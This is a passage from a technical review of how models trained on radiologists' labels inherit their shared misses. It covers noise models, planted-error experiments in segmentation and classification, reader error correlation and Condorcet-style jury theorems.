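With only a few readers, majority-vote labels already include nearly all of the clear lesions. Adding more readers only drops subtle lesions that most readers miss but a small group sometimes marks by chance.

Labels from other readers could help, because the shared error is specific to the group of readers who supplied the labels. If specialists who mark the subtle lesions 80% of the time supplied half of the labels, the call rate would rise to 0.55, and the model would mark all of these lesions.

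The example also assumes that the model can tell subtle lesions from clear ones. If it could not, it would learn a single call rate of 0.7 for both and mark all 150. This is why a student's failure to fit an error matters in the theory of weak supervisors.

### Partial and complete shared misses

Most, but not all, readers miss the subtle lesions in this example. Readers still mark these lesions more often than they mark normal images, so the labels contain some evidence of them, which can be used by lowering the cutoff.

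To see the drawback of this, we can add 850 images without a lesion. Of these, 800 are plainly normal, and 3% of readers mark a lesion on each. The other 50 show something harmless that resembles a lesion, such as a scar, and 40% of readers mark it as one.

| | Lesions found (of 150) | False alarms (of 850) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 105 | 44 |
| Model, cutoff 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Model, cutoff 0.35 | 100 | 50 |
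| Model, cutoff 0.2 | 150 | 50 |
| Model, cutoff 0.02 | 150 | 850 |

At a cutoff of 0.2, the model finds every lesion, but it also marks every scar. Any cutoff low enough to catch the subtle lesions will also mark the scars, because the scars have a higher call rate. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.35 adds the scars but no lesions. For a dangerous cancer, finding 50 more lesions is probably worth 50 false alarms. With 5,000 scars in the collection, finding the same 50 lesions would mean 5,000 false alarms.

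Now suppose a complete shared miss, where readers mark the subtle lesions only 3% of the time, as often as they mark plainly normal images. The model can mark these lesions only if the cutoff falls below 0.03, and then it marks all 1,000 images. The pixels may well contain signs of the lesions, but training rewards the model only for predicting labels, and those signs don't help it do that.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, describe this case in general terms. Let m(x) be the readers' miss rate when an image of kind x contains a lesion, and let a(x) be their false-alarm rate when an image of the same kind does not. Let p(x) be the true share of such images that contain a lesion. The call rate is

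c(x) = (1 − m(x)) p(x) + a(x) (1 − p(x))

If m(x) + a(x) equals 1, p(x) drops out of the equation and the call rate is a(x). This happens with the complete shared miss, where the miss rate m(x) is 0.97 and the false-alarm rate a(x) is 0.03.

Proofs that a model can learn from wrong labels usually exclude this case by assumption. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two rates to add up to less than 1 for every image, and notes that labels that are informative only on average aren't enough. Across all 150 lesions, the readers' miss rate would be only 39%, so the labels would look informative overall even though they are uninformative for a third of the lesions.

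In practice, whether a miss is partial or complete also depends on the amount of data. If readers mark a rare lesion 5% of the time and normal images 3% of the time, the miss is partial, but a model would need roughly 500 labeled examples of that lesion for the difference to exceed two standard errors. With 20 examples, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance, so the miss is effectively complete.

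### Accuracy at one cutoff and area under the ROC curve

With a cutoff of 0.5, the model gets the same result for both kinds of miss. It finds 100 lesions, misses 50 and raises no false alarms, for an accuracy of 95% on the 1,000 images. That result alone doesn't show whether a lower cutoff would help.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve can show the difference. It plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cutoff. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random image with a lesion gets a higher confidence than a random image without one, with ties counting as half.

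In the partial case, the clear lesions outrank all 850 images without lesions, and the subtle lesions outrank all but the 50 scars. The AUC is 125,000/127,500, or 0.98. In the complete case, the subtle lesions tie with the normal images and rank below the scars, so the AUC falls to 0.82.

A model with an AUC of 0.98 can still miss a third of all lesions at the cutoff its users have chosen. Without the scars, the AUC in the partial case would be a perfect 1, and the model would still find none of the subtle lesions at a cutoff of 0.5. AUC measures how well the model ranks images, and users benefit from a good ranking only if they also choose a good cutoff.

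Picking the right cutoff requires correct labels. If developers choose the cutoff that agrees best with the single-reader labels, they will end up near 0.5, because most labels on the subtle lesions are 0. Computing the AUC against the single-reader labels has a similar flaw, since the AUC rises when the model ranks the scars above the subtle lesions.

### Errors that depend only on the class

Statistical models of label noise (errors in training labels) differ in what the error rate depends on. Under class-dependent noise, it depends only on the true answer, so every lesion has the same chance of being missed, whether it is obvious or faint, and every image without a lesion has the same chance of a false alarm.

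Errors of this kind are easy to repair, even if most readers make them. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best classifier for the true ones only in its cutoff. The correct cutoff for the call rate is

(1 − m + a)/2

If readers missed 70% of lesions of every kind and raised false alarms on 5% of other images, they would call a lesion at a rate of 0.3 on images with one and 0.05 on the rest. A cutoff of (1 − 0.7 + 0.05)/2 = 0.175 would separate the two groups perfectly. The method works as long as the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate a add up to less than 1. It can also be used during training, by weighting errors on positive and negative labels differently. On artificial data, it reached an accuracy of over 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted.

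The same correction does harm in the example with clear and subtle lesions. The average miss rate there is 0.30 and the average false-alarm rate is 0.052, so the formula gives a cutoff of about 0.38. The scars, at 0.4, are above this cutoff and the subtle lesions, at 0.3, are below it, so the model produces 50 more false alarms and detects no additional lesions.

The call rates alone show that the assumption is wrong. If every lesion had a miss rate of 0.30, no kind of image could have a call rate above 0.7, but the clear lesions have a call rate of 0.9. This shows only that the error rate varies between images, not which of the images with call rates of 0.3 and 0.4 contain lesions.

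### Errors that depend on the image

Under image-dependent noise, some kinds of images are mislabeled more often than others. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) both treat this as more realistic than errors spread evenly over all images.

Image-dependent errors can still be harmless. Menon and colleagues study the case where the error rate e(x) for an image is the same whether or not it contains a lesion. The equation for the call rate then becomes

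c(x) − ½ = (1 − 2e(x)) (p(x) − ½)

As long as e(x) is below one half for every kind of image, the call rate and the true probability are on the same side of 0.5, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. Menon and colleagues trained two simple methods to tell handwritten sixes from sevens. They left out the most ambiguous digits and gave the more easily confused of the remaining ones a higher chance of a wrong label. With about 30% of the labels wrong, the methods still classified 94.5% and 95.7% of new digits correctly.

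The guarantee covers only the 0.5 cutoff, which is a serious limitation in medicine, where a doctor may want to follow up a shadow with a 20% chance of being cancer. Suppose one kind of shadow is cancer in 25% of patients, and its images are sharp, so readers misread only 5% of them. Their call rate is 0.275. Another kind is cancer in 15% of patients, but its images are blurry and readers misread 30% of them, which gives a call rate of 0.36. The model therefore ranks the second kind as more suspicious, although it is less likely to be cancer. Both call rates are correctly below 0.5, but no cutoff on the call rate can select the patients whose risk is above 20% without also selecting the others.

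Image-dependent noise can also lower the AUC, because it can change the ranking. Class-dependent noise can't lower the AUC, at least with enough data, because it shrinks all the differences between call rates by the same factor, which preserves their order. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) likewise finds that training for a high AUC on labels with class-dependent noise remains consistent with a high AUC on the true labels. Menon and colleagues extend this result to some image-dependent errors. Their main condition is that error rates rise steadily as images become more ambiguous, and they also limit how the gap between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate can change. The scars in the example break these conditions, because readers mark them more often than they mark real lesions.

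Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the condition for the general case, where the error rate can depend on both the image and the true answer. Provided m(x) + a(x) is below 1, the noisy labels and the true labels favor the same answer at a cutoff of 0.5 when

(m(x) − a(x)) / [(2p(x) − 1)(1 − m(x) − a(x))] < 1

When a lesion is certainly present, p(x) is 1 and the condition reduces to m(x) < ½, which the clear lesions satisfy and the subtle ones do not.

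The condition can fail at much lower error rates when images are ambiguous. Suppose a kind of shadow is a tumor in 60% of patients, and readers miss 30% of those tumors and raise false alarms on 10% of the harmless shadows. The left side of the condition is then 0.2/(0.2 × 0.6), or about 1.7. Readers usually judge both the tumors and the harmless shadows correctly, but they mark only 46% of all these shadows, so the model leaves them unmarked even though most are tumors.

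When the condition fails, Cannings and colleagues add a term to their bound on the model's error. This term is the gap in accuracy between the best classifier for the noisy labels and the best one for the true labels, and it doesn't shrink as the training set grows. In the set of 1,000 images, the 50 missed lesions make the gap 5 percentage points.

A shared error can occasionally help. If a certain kind of shadow is a tumor in 60% of patients but readers mark it as a tumor 90% of the time, their shared error is +0.3. At a cutoff of 0.5, the correct answer is "tumor", and it would need far fewer labels to win a majority vote than if every label came from a biopsy. Cannings and colleagues prove that errors which push ambiguous images toward their likelier answer can improve a classifier that copies the majority label of the most similar images. But the model's confidence then no longer reflects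 the patient's risk.

All these results assume a model flexible enough to learn a separate call rate for each kind of image. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method, separates two classes with a single straight boundary. Cannings and colleagues show that it generally fails to recover even from purely random errors unless the classes are equally common.

### Whether a different training method can remove shared error

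One might object that researchers have designed training methods specifically for wrong labels. Many of them replace cross-entropy with a "robust" loss that limits how much a single wrong label can pull on the model. A simple version charges 1 − q when the label is 1 and q when it is 0, so that no label can cost more than 1. For images with call rate c, the average penalty is

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q = c + (1 − 2c)q

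The penalty is lowest at q = 1 if c is above 0.5 and at q = 0 if c is below 0.5, so this loss builds the 0.5 cutoff into the training itself.

For the subtle lesions, the robust loss is worse than ordinary training with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy gives them a confidence of 0.3, so a lower cutoff can still detect them. The robust loss pushes their confidence to 0, the same as for normal images, which turns a partial shared miss into a complete one. Real training seldom reaches the exact minimum of the loss, so the model may still rank some subtle lesions above normal images.

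This result is consistent with the limits of the mathematical guarantees for robust losses. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) proves that such losses tolerate wrong labels up to the same point as a majority vote, which is 50% for a yes-or-no finding. The labels on the subtle lesions exceed that limit, since 70% of them are wrong.

Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, has done better in experiments. Hibi and colleagues trained networks to recognize pneumonia on children's chest X-rays after adding errors to the labels. In one version, they relabeled up to half of the pneumonia images as normal. Their regularized network had to give similar outputs for two randomly flipped copies of the same X-ray. Its AUC was between 75% and 84%, compared with 65% to 79% for an ordinary network.

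But they picked the images to relabel at random, so a faint pneumonia was no more likely to get a wrong label than an obvious one. This is class-dependent noise, which doesn't change the correct ranking, and the ordinary network did worse largely because it memorized individual wrong labels. A network can learn a shared miss without memorizing individual labels. If most readers overlook lesions behind a rib, the labels consistently show no lesion there, and a regularized network can easily learn that simple pattern.

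Another approach is to find and discard suspicious labels. For the subtle lesions, a program that looks for labels at odds with the general pattern would tend to discard the correct ones, because only 30% of the labels are correct.

In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), Oyen, Kucer and colleagues tested several of these methods on artificial data with ten categories. When they concentrated wrong labels on the examples that most clearly belonged to their category, accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. A method that removes suspect examples and another that gives them less weight both helped at 10%. At higher rates, the removal method had little effect, and the weighting method did worse than ordinary training. Oyen and colleagues also compared four methods on everyday photographs, and none was clearly best.

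Future methods may do better, but reader labels alone limit what any method can achieve. Im and Grigas (2023) prove this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* by constructing two situations that produce identical labels. In medical terms, suppose that at one hospital two thirds of one kind of shadow are tumors, and readers miss a quarter of the tumors but never raise a false alarm. They mark ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the shadows as tumors. At another hospital, one third of the shadows are tumors, and readers catch all of them but also mark a quarter of the harmless ones, so they mark ⅓ + ⅔ × ¼ = ½.

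The best decision is to mark these shadows at the first hospital and leave them unmarked at the second. Even a million labels from one hospital would look the same as a million from the other, so any method must guess or get at least one hospital wrong. Im and Grigas show that, for every method and any number of labels, the resulting loss of accuracy in the worst case is at least ρ/16, where ρ is an upper limit on m(x) + a(x).

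They also show that ordinary training, which treats all the labels as correct, loses at most 3ρ once the training set is large. No other method can therefore improve on its worst case by more than a factor of 48, which still leaves plenty of room for practical gains. *Label Noise* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for any number of categories, with bounds that nearly match.

Telling the two hospitals apart would require information from outside the labels. Im and Grigas mention correct labels for some images, or a strong assumption about how the errors arise. Biopsies of 50 such shadows would probably be enough, since about 33 would be tumors at the first hospital and about 17 at the second.

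## Experiments that plant random and consistent errors in training labels

To test the theory, researchers start with labels they trust, damage some of them in a known way, train a model on the result and score its predictions against undamaged labels. Most of these experiments use outlines of tumors, organs or cells. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap.

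### Warped, shifted and cropped tumor outlines

Vorontsov and Kadoury trained four networks to outline brain tumors on MRI scans. To imitate random errors, they placed a 3 × 3 grid of points over each training outline and moved every point by a random distance. This stretched the outline differently each time but left it roughly correct on average. To imitate a consistent error, they moved every outline by the same number of pixels. They also cut away about half of each tumor's area, either at random or always on the left.

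| Planted error | Loss in Dice score |
|---|---|
| Mild random warping | None measurable |
| Unrealistically strong random warping | 4–6% |
| Every outline shifted by 5 pixels | About 10% |
| Every outline shifted by 30 pixels | About 53% for three networks, 27% for the fourth |
| Random part cut away | None |
| Left side always cut away | 5–8% |

Shifting the labels lowered the scores about as much as one would expect if the networks copied the shift. For a square tumor 50 pixels wide, moving the outline sideways by 5 pixels gives a Dice score of 0.90, and moving it by 30 pixels gives 0.40.

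The network that lost only 27% was also trained to turn scans with a tumor into healthy-looking scans and back. To do this, it had to locate the tumor from the image, regardless of where the outline was. Two of the other networks also learned from scans without outlines, but in ways that didn't require finding the tumor, and they did no better than the network trained on outlines alone. The extra scans therefore helped only when they came with correct information about tumors, in this case which scans contained one.

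Removing the left half of each tumor from the training labels harmed the networks surprisingly little. A network that had learned to outline only the right half of every tumor would have a Dice score of 0.67. A model can copy a consistent error only if it can tell where the error applies, and these networks probably had trouble doing so because tissue looks much the same in both halves of a tumor.

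### Errors that change on every pass

Vorontsov and Kadoury regenerated almost all of their errors each time a network went through the training data. After 50 passes, a network would have trained on 50 different warps of the same outline, as if 50 readers had drawn it, whereas a real label from a single reader never changes. A constant shift stays the same when regenerated, so the experiment makes random errors look less harmful relative to consistent ones than they would be with real readers.

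One of their results suggests that this mattered. When they supplied outlines for only about 1% of the patients, even the strongest warping had no effect on the score. With so few patients, errors had little chance to cancel between images, but they could still cancel between passes over the same image.

Labels that stay wrong can do much more harm. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gave random wrong labels to half of about 90,000 training images of colon tissue in nine categories. The version of an ordinary network that best matched a separate set of labels with similar errors classified 93% of new images correctly. By the end of training, the network had memorized the wrong labels and its accuracy had fallen to 52%.

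Vorontsov and Kadoury did keep one error fixed. They gave a share of the scans the outline of a different scan, as a filing mistake might. These mismatches lowered the score far more than discarding the same share of scans did.

The mismatches behave more like individual error, although Vorontsov and Kadoury class them as a biased error. The wrong outlines come from many scans, so they are scattered around the brain, and enough correct outlines of similar tumors could outweigh them. They can still do more harm than missing data. By the information measure used earlier for noisy labels, 80 correct yes-or-no labels carry 80 bits, while 100 labels of which an unknown 20 are wrong carry only about 28. Discarding the wrong labels would be better, but developers usually don't know which ones they are.

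### Errors at the edge of an organ

Heller, Dean and Papanikolopoulos (2018), in *Imperfect Segmentation Labels*, compared three kinds of error in liver outlines on CT scans. They flipped random voxels (three-dimensional pixels), made the edges jagged by shifting the ends of each row, or made the outline wavy by moving points on it toward or away from the center. They adjusted each kind of error until the training labels had a set Dice score against the originals. The table shows the results for U-Net, a common network for drawing outlines, which scored 0.913 when trained on the original labels.

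| Dice score of the training labels | Random voxels | Jagged edges | Wavy outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.912 | 0.893 | 0.888 |
| 0.90 | 0.921 | 0.832 | 0.819 |
| 0.85 | 0.918 | 0.806 | 0.752 |

Randomly flipping voxel labels did no harm, even when it made the labels much less accurate than the network's own output. A flipped voxel is surrounded by correctly labeled ones, so a single scan contains many labels that counteract the error. A misplaced edge mislabels a whole strip of neighboring voxels in the same way, and only other scans can counteract it. Human errors in outlines are mostly misplaced edges, so experiments that flip random voxels greatly underestimate the harm these errors do.

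The wavy outlines were the most harmful, although the distances by which the researchers moved the points averaged zero. Heller and colleagues note that the wavy edges, unlike the jagged ones, do not stay centered on the true edge, so the wavy outlines may also have contained some consistent error. The researchers did not add a bias deliberately. They expected a model to copy a single expert's bias, and left open what would happen with several experts whose biases differ.

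### Missing cells, extra cells and a minority error that wins

Vadineanu (2025), in *Deep learning solutions for domain-specific image segmentation*, planted errors in the labels of computer-generated microscope images, for which the simulation supplies the correct outlines. Each stack of images had one simulated annotator, whose mistakes stayed fixed throughout training. Omitting the outlines of up to 30% of the cells at random barely affected two of the three networks, because a network learns the majority label among similar cells and at least 70% of them still had an outline.

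When the simulated annotators made their outlines too large or too small by a random amount, the Dice score fell by up to 5% for large cells and 19% for small ones. Vadineanu calls this bias, but it is closer to an individual reader's tendency than to a shared error, because the amount varied between annotators. With only 25 stacks to train on, these individual errors had limited opportunity to average out, and an outline error of the same width covers a larger share of a small cell.

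The effect of outlining cells of the wrong type depended heavily on their size. Adding small cells to the labels for large ones did little harm, but adding large cells to the labels for small ones lowered the Dice score by an average of 23% for every additional 10% of the large cells included. A majority vote would have left the large cells out as long as fewer than half of them had an outline.

The training method may explain why the vote failed. These networks were trained to maximize the Dice score, which has no fixed cutoff at 0.5, instead of minimizing cross-entropy. Suppose the small cells have a total area of 1, the large cells have a total area of 10, and 30% of the large cells are outlined by mistake. The labels then cover 1 + 3 = 4. Marking only the small cells gives a Dice score against these labels of 2 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.40, while marking every cell gives 2 × 4/(11 + 4) = 0.53.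 The network therefore scores higher in training by marking all the large cells, even though the labels correctly leave 70% of them without an outline.

Training with the Dice score can also help a network. Vorontsov and Kadoury used a version of it too. If a network can't predict which half of a tumor the labels will leave out, it scores best by outlining the whole tumor.

### Errors in one direction on randomly chosen images

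Label errors can all go in one direction without being shared errors in the sense used here. In an experiment on children's chest X-rays, Hibi and colleagues relabeled pneumonia images as normal, normal images as pneumonia, or both. All three kinds of error lowered an ordinary network's AUC by similar amounts, between 0.004 and 0.005 for each percentage point of wrong labels, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.74). With five training runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

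Hibi and colleagues chose the images to relabel at random within each class, so the network had no feature of the image from which to learn the error. Their result therefore need not contradict the finding that consistent errors are worse than random ones. A one-sided error could still have made the model miss many more cases at a fixed cutoff, which the AUC would not show.

If all readers share a similar bias, for example because the pixels around a lesion are ambiguous, Hibi and colleagues expect training to succeed but the model to be "accurate but biased". They recommend testing such a model on images from elsewhere, which helps only if the readers who label those images don't have the same bias.

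Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, found that consistent errors in heart ultrasound labels harmed the network's performance more than random errors did. The random errors could affect any of three heart structures. The consistent errors always took the same form, such as drawing every structure too small or labeling the heart muscle as part of the left ventricle. Random errors had little effect, and the network still performed fairly well when consistent errors affected up to half of the images.

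This resilience may not extend to errors concentrated in one kind of image, because Islam and colleagues also chose the affected images at random. For any kind of heart image, correct outlines were therefore at least as common as wrong ones until the errors passed 50%. They argue that annotation errors in practice affect less than 10% of the data, which would make their tests a worst case. But even when only 10% of all outlines are wrong, those can include every outline for one kind of image.

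The same researchers tried to repair suspicious labels by replacing them with the network's own recent predictions, which can correct a consistent error only until the network learns it. When 12.5% of the images had outlines that were too small, this raised the Dice score of the damaged labels from 0.52 to 0.87. When half of the images had such outlines, the score rose only to 0.54.

### Errors that follow the image

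Deleting the labels for findings that readers are most likely to overlook imitates a shared miss more closely. In *Brain Metastasis Segmentation Network Trained with Robustness to Annotations*, Yi, Grøvik and colleagues (2020) started with scans of 100 patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. They deleted the labels for half of the tumors, either at random or starting with the smallest. A network trained on all the labels found 80% of the tumors in new patients.

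| Training labels | Tumors found, ordinary training | Tumors found, adjusted training |
|---|---|---|
| Half deleted at random | 8% | 78% |
| Smallest half deleted | 14% | 71% |

The adjusted training gives less weight to the label "no tumor" by partly replacing it with the network's own current guess. It recovered nearly all of the performance lost to random deletions. It also appeared to recover most of the performance lost when the smallest tumors were deleted first, but in that case the network missed every tumor less than 4.8 millimeters across. Yi and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to treat the features of small tumors as normal, and that no adjustment can recover a signal missing from the labels.

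The network found 71% of the tumors although its labels covered only the largest half. If the tumors in the new patients were of similar sizes, it must have found some smaller than any labeled in training. A tumor slightly below the size limit looks almost the same as one slightly above it, so the network had no sharp boundary to learn.

The collapse under ordinary training is a reason to be cautious about the theory. Deleting half of the tumors at random gives a call rate of 0.5, and the researchers counted any voxel with a confidence above 0.1, so ideal training would have found these tumors easily. The network was far from ideal because it had only 100 patients to learn from and very few tumor voxels in each scan.

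Ma and colleagues used another method to plant errors that follow the image. They used a separate network to determine which wrong categories were plausible for each tissue image, then drew the wrong label from those. With 50% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 76%, compared with 93% for errors spread evenly. With 20% wrong, both kinds of error did similarly little harm, as one would expect from a vote. At 50%, evenly spread errors still leave the correct category far ahead, as in the digit experiment, but the vote is nearly tied if most of the errors on an image go to a single lookalike category.

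In this method, the image affects which mistake occurs but not how likely a mistake is, so the method doesn't test what happens when readers are usually right but fail on one kind of image. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) uses it to test a classifier built on quantum circuits. With at least 30% of the labels wrong, the classifier beat its competitors on all six data sets when the errors were evenly spread. The paper claims no such advantage for errors that depend on the image, because they partly match the smooth patterns that the classifier is designed to learn.

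### Errors in one recognizable group

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested the same labeling error in a group the model could recognize and in one it could not. They trained networks to identify dense breast tissue on about 190,000 mammograms. Within a group, they relabeled 30% of the patients with moderately dense tissue as not dense.

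When the label errors were in a random third of the images, sensitivity in that third barely changed, from 91.6% to 91.0%. When they were in the images from Fujifilm machines, sensitivity on those images fell from 92.3% to 75.0%. A network can tell perfectly which manufacturer's machine took a mammogram, so it could learn a call rate of about 0.7 for moderately dense tissue on Fujifilm images alone. Errors in the random third instead lowered the call rate to about 0.9 on all images. False alarms on Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, so a lower cutoff for those images might have recovered much of the lost sensitivity.

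*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports the same pattern across several medical data sets. The researchers relabeled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. The relabeling did no statistically significant harm when a network had difficulty recognizing the group, and it did more harm when the group was easier to recognize.

Stanley and colleagues also planted the error in images from Hologic machines, which made up 89% of the collection. Sensitivity for these images was still 89.8% when the cutoff was chosen using correct labels, but only 51.8% when it was chosen using labels with the same error. The researchers set the cutoff to allow 10% false alarms, and the wrong labels made many correct detections count as false alarms, which raised the cutoff. Most of the harm in this case came from choosing the cutoff with wrong labels, and correcting the labels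 of the validation images alone would have prevented it.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) shrank the outlines of women's faces in a set of photographs and left the men's unchanged. They measured the accuracy gap between the two groups with a score similar to Dice.

| Women's outlines shrunk | Gap against correct outlines | Gap against damaged outlines |
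|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 points | 11.4 points |
| 75% | 17.0 points | 10.0 points |

The true gap tripled once most of the women's outlines were wrong, as expected if the model follows the majority of its labels. Scored against the damaged outlines, the model appeared to become slightly fairer because it had begun to reproduce their errors. The researchers found similar distortions with microscope images of cells and photographs of skin lesions.

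When all of the women's outlines were shrunk, the true gap was 21.0 points, and two training methods designed for noisy labels did not reduce it (21.1 and 21.3 points). Parikh and colleagues reduced it to about 9 points by training one network with a separate setting for each group and then using the men's setting for everyone. This method uses correct information from outside the damaged labels, but it requires knowing which group has the better labels, and it fails if both groups have the same error.

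### Labels from another model

In *Good Enough?* (2025), Jaus, Marinov and colleagues took four data sets of abdominal CT scans, ranging from 100 to 5,200 scans, and replaced the organ labels with the predictions of seven existing models, one model at a time. A model makes the same mistake each time it is given the same image, so when one model labels a whole data set, nearly all of its error is shared error.

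Networks trained on better labels were clearly more accurate, but improving labels that were already good brought smaller gains. In the largest data set, accuracy leveled off early, and the researchers think the quantity of data made up for imperfect labels. That suggests the new networks didn't copy every mistake of the model that had labeled their scans. Some of those mistakes may have been too irregular to learn, such as the breaks between slices left by one labeling model that worked on each slice separately.

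When Jaus and colleagues then trained the networks further on a smaller set with high-quality labels, the quality of the original labels no longer made a noticeable difference. Even labels with a Dice score of 0.39 on the largest data set were useful for the first stage of training. Further training on correct labels, if they are available, can therefore undo the effect of a consistent error in a large training set.

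### How planted errors differ from human ones

Planted errors show what a model does with a given mistake, but not how often readers make that mistake or how many of them share it. Planted errors are also usually much simpler than real ones. *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (2025) criticizes the common practice of enlarging or shrinking every outline by a fixed margin, because human errors are irregular and concentrated at certain parts of the border.

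Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency*, looked for real errors in 1,000 heart CT scans, each with a single set of outlines of the coronary arteries. They searched about three million small cross-sections for pairs that looked almost identical but had very different outlines. Such conflicts affected 0.44% of cross-sections where the vessel ran along one of the scan's axes and 2.24% where it ran most obliquely. An oblique vessel appears on a slice as a long ellipse with blurred edges, which is harder to outline. Conflicts were also more common in small and faint vessels.

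Real errors therefore depend on the image, unlike the randomly placed errors in most experiments. But Zhu and Xu's search could detect only inconsistent outlines. If annotators had always drawn oblique vessels too narrow, similar cross-sections would have had similar outlines, and the search would have missed the error.

To measure a consistent human error, researchers need a reference other than human outlines. In *On the Risk of Manual Annotations in 3D Confocal Microscopy*, Sonneck et al. (2023) used cells in which a fluorescent protein marks the edge of the nucleus. A model trained on manual outlines could be off by more than 30% in later measurements. The protein signal let them see how much of the real human error in those outlines the model had inherited.

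## How far real readers miss the same findings

Breast cancer screening provides unusually good data on how often readers miss the same finding. Several European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), then follow the women until their next screening to learn who had cancer. Researchers can then count the cancers that only one radiologist missed and those that both missed.

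Real readers' misses are neither fully independent nor identical, and a correlation can express where they fall in between.

### Averaging readers whose errors are correlated

Suppose each reader's error has variance s², and the errors of any two readers have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n readers' errors consists of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average error:

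s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding readers shrinks the second term, but the variance never falls below rs². With n independent readers the variance would be s²/n, so n correlated readers give the same variance as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. That number can't exceed 1/r.

| Correlation r | Worth of 2 readers | Worth of 10 readers | Worth of unlimited readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | Unlimited |
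| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.54 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

In the shape-matching experiment by Wang and colleagues, different radiologists' errors correlated at 0.22. If that figure held in the clinic, averaging the readings of any number of radiologists would reduce error no more than averaging about 4.5 readings with independent errors.

The formula covers only errors that vary from image to image. If every reader overestimates every cyst by 3 milliliters, the error is constant and doesn't affect the correlation. Readers can therefore have a low correlation and still share a large bias.

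### Why readers who never confer miss the same cancers

Two radiologists can miss the same cancers without influencing each other, because some cancers are harder to see. Suppose a program has 100 obvious cancers with a call rate of 0.9 and 100 faint ones with a call rate of 0.6. A typical radiologist finds 150 of the 200, or 75%, and misses 10 obvious cancers and 40 faint ones.

A second radiologist, working alone, finds 90% of those 10 and 60% of those 40, or 33 of the 50. If misses were independent across all cancers, the second radiologist would find 75% of them, or about 38. The second finds fewer because a cancer the first missed was probably a faint one, even though the first's miss doesn't change the second's chance of finding any particular cancer.

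If readers are independent for each image, the correlation between their misses depends only on how much the call rate c varies among cancers:

r = Var(c) / [c̄(1 − c̄)]

Here c̄ is the average call rate. In the example, r is 0.0225/0.1875, or 0.12.

A model with a cutoff of 0.5 would still find all 200 cancers, because most readers mark both kinds. A correlation above zero therefore doesn't prove that a model will inherit any misses. The number it inherits depends on how many cancers have a call rate below one half.

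### Juries that all see the same evidence

Political theorists have studied a similar problem in juries and electorates. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about voters choosing between two answers. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the votes are independent given the correct answer, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 100,000 such voters, each right only 51% of the time, the majority would practically never be wrong.

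Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, reject this conclusion because votes are almost never independent in the required sense. They credit Krishna Ladha's papers from the 1990s with showing that shared information and other common causes correlate votes even if voters don't influence one another. In their own example, a government asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never talk to each other, but they all read the same misleading bank balance sheets and use the same faulty theory, so they tend to be wrong together.

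In most earlier models of correlated votes, a majority verdict still became almost certain to be correct as the jury grew, only more slowly, as long as the correlation was not too high. Dietrich and List (2004) reached a different result in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, where the shared evidence may be misleading. For example, the wind might have blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors can't raise it above that limit.

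Radiologists who look at the same X-ray are like jurors who see the same evidence. If the heart completely hides a nodule, the image is misleading, and a thousand radiologists would do no better than one. But Dietrich and List also assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. That assumption fails when a nodule is visible beside a rib but only 30% of readers notice it.

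Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem covers this case by letting a voter's chance of being right depend on the problem, which includes the circumstances all the voters share. A problem is easy if that chance is above one half and difficult if it is below. A very large group gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy. For cancers, the chance of being right is the call rate, and the theorem gives the same result as a model with a cutoff of 0.5.

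The majority vote of a large group can be right less often than a single voter. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are slightly difficult, and voters are right 99% of the time on the easy half and 49% of the time on the difficult half. A single voter is right 74% of the time on average, but the majority vote of a very large group is right only 50% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann show that larger groups are at least as good as smaller ones if easy problems are common enough relative to difficult ones. For every e, problems that a member has a ½ + e chance of judging correctly must be at least as common as problems with a ½ − e chance. The earlier example of clear and subtle lesions doesn't meet this condition, because no lesions have a call rate of 0.7 to balance the subtle ones at 0.3.

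### Two radiologists and 866 cancers

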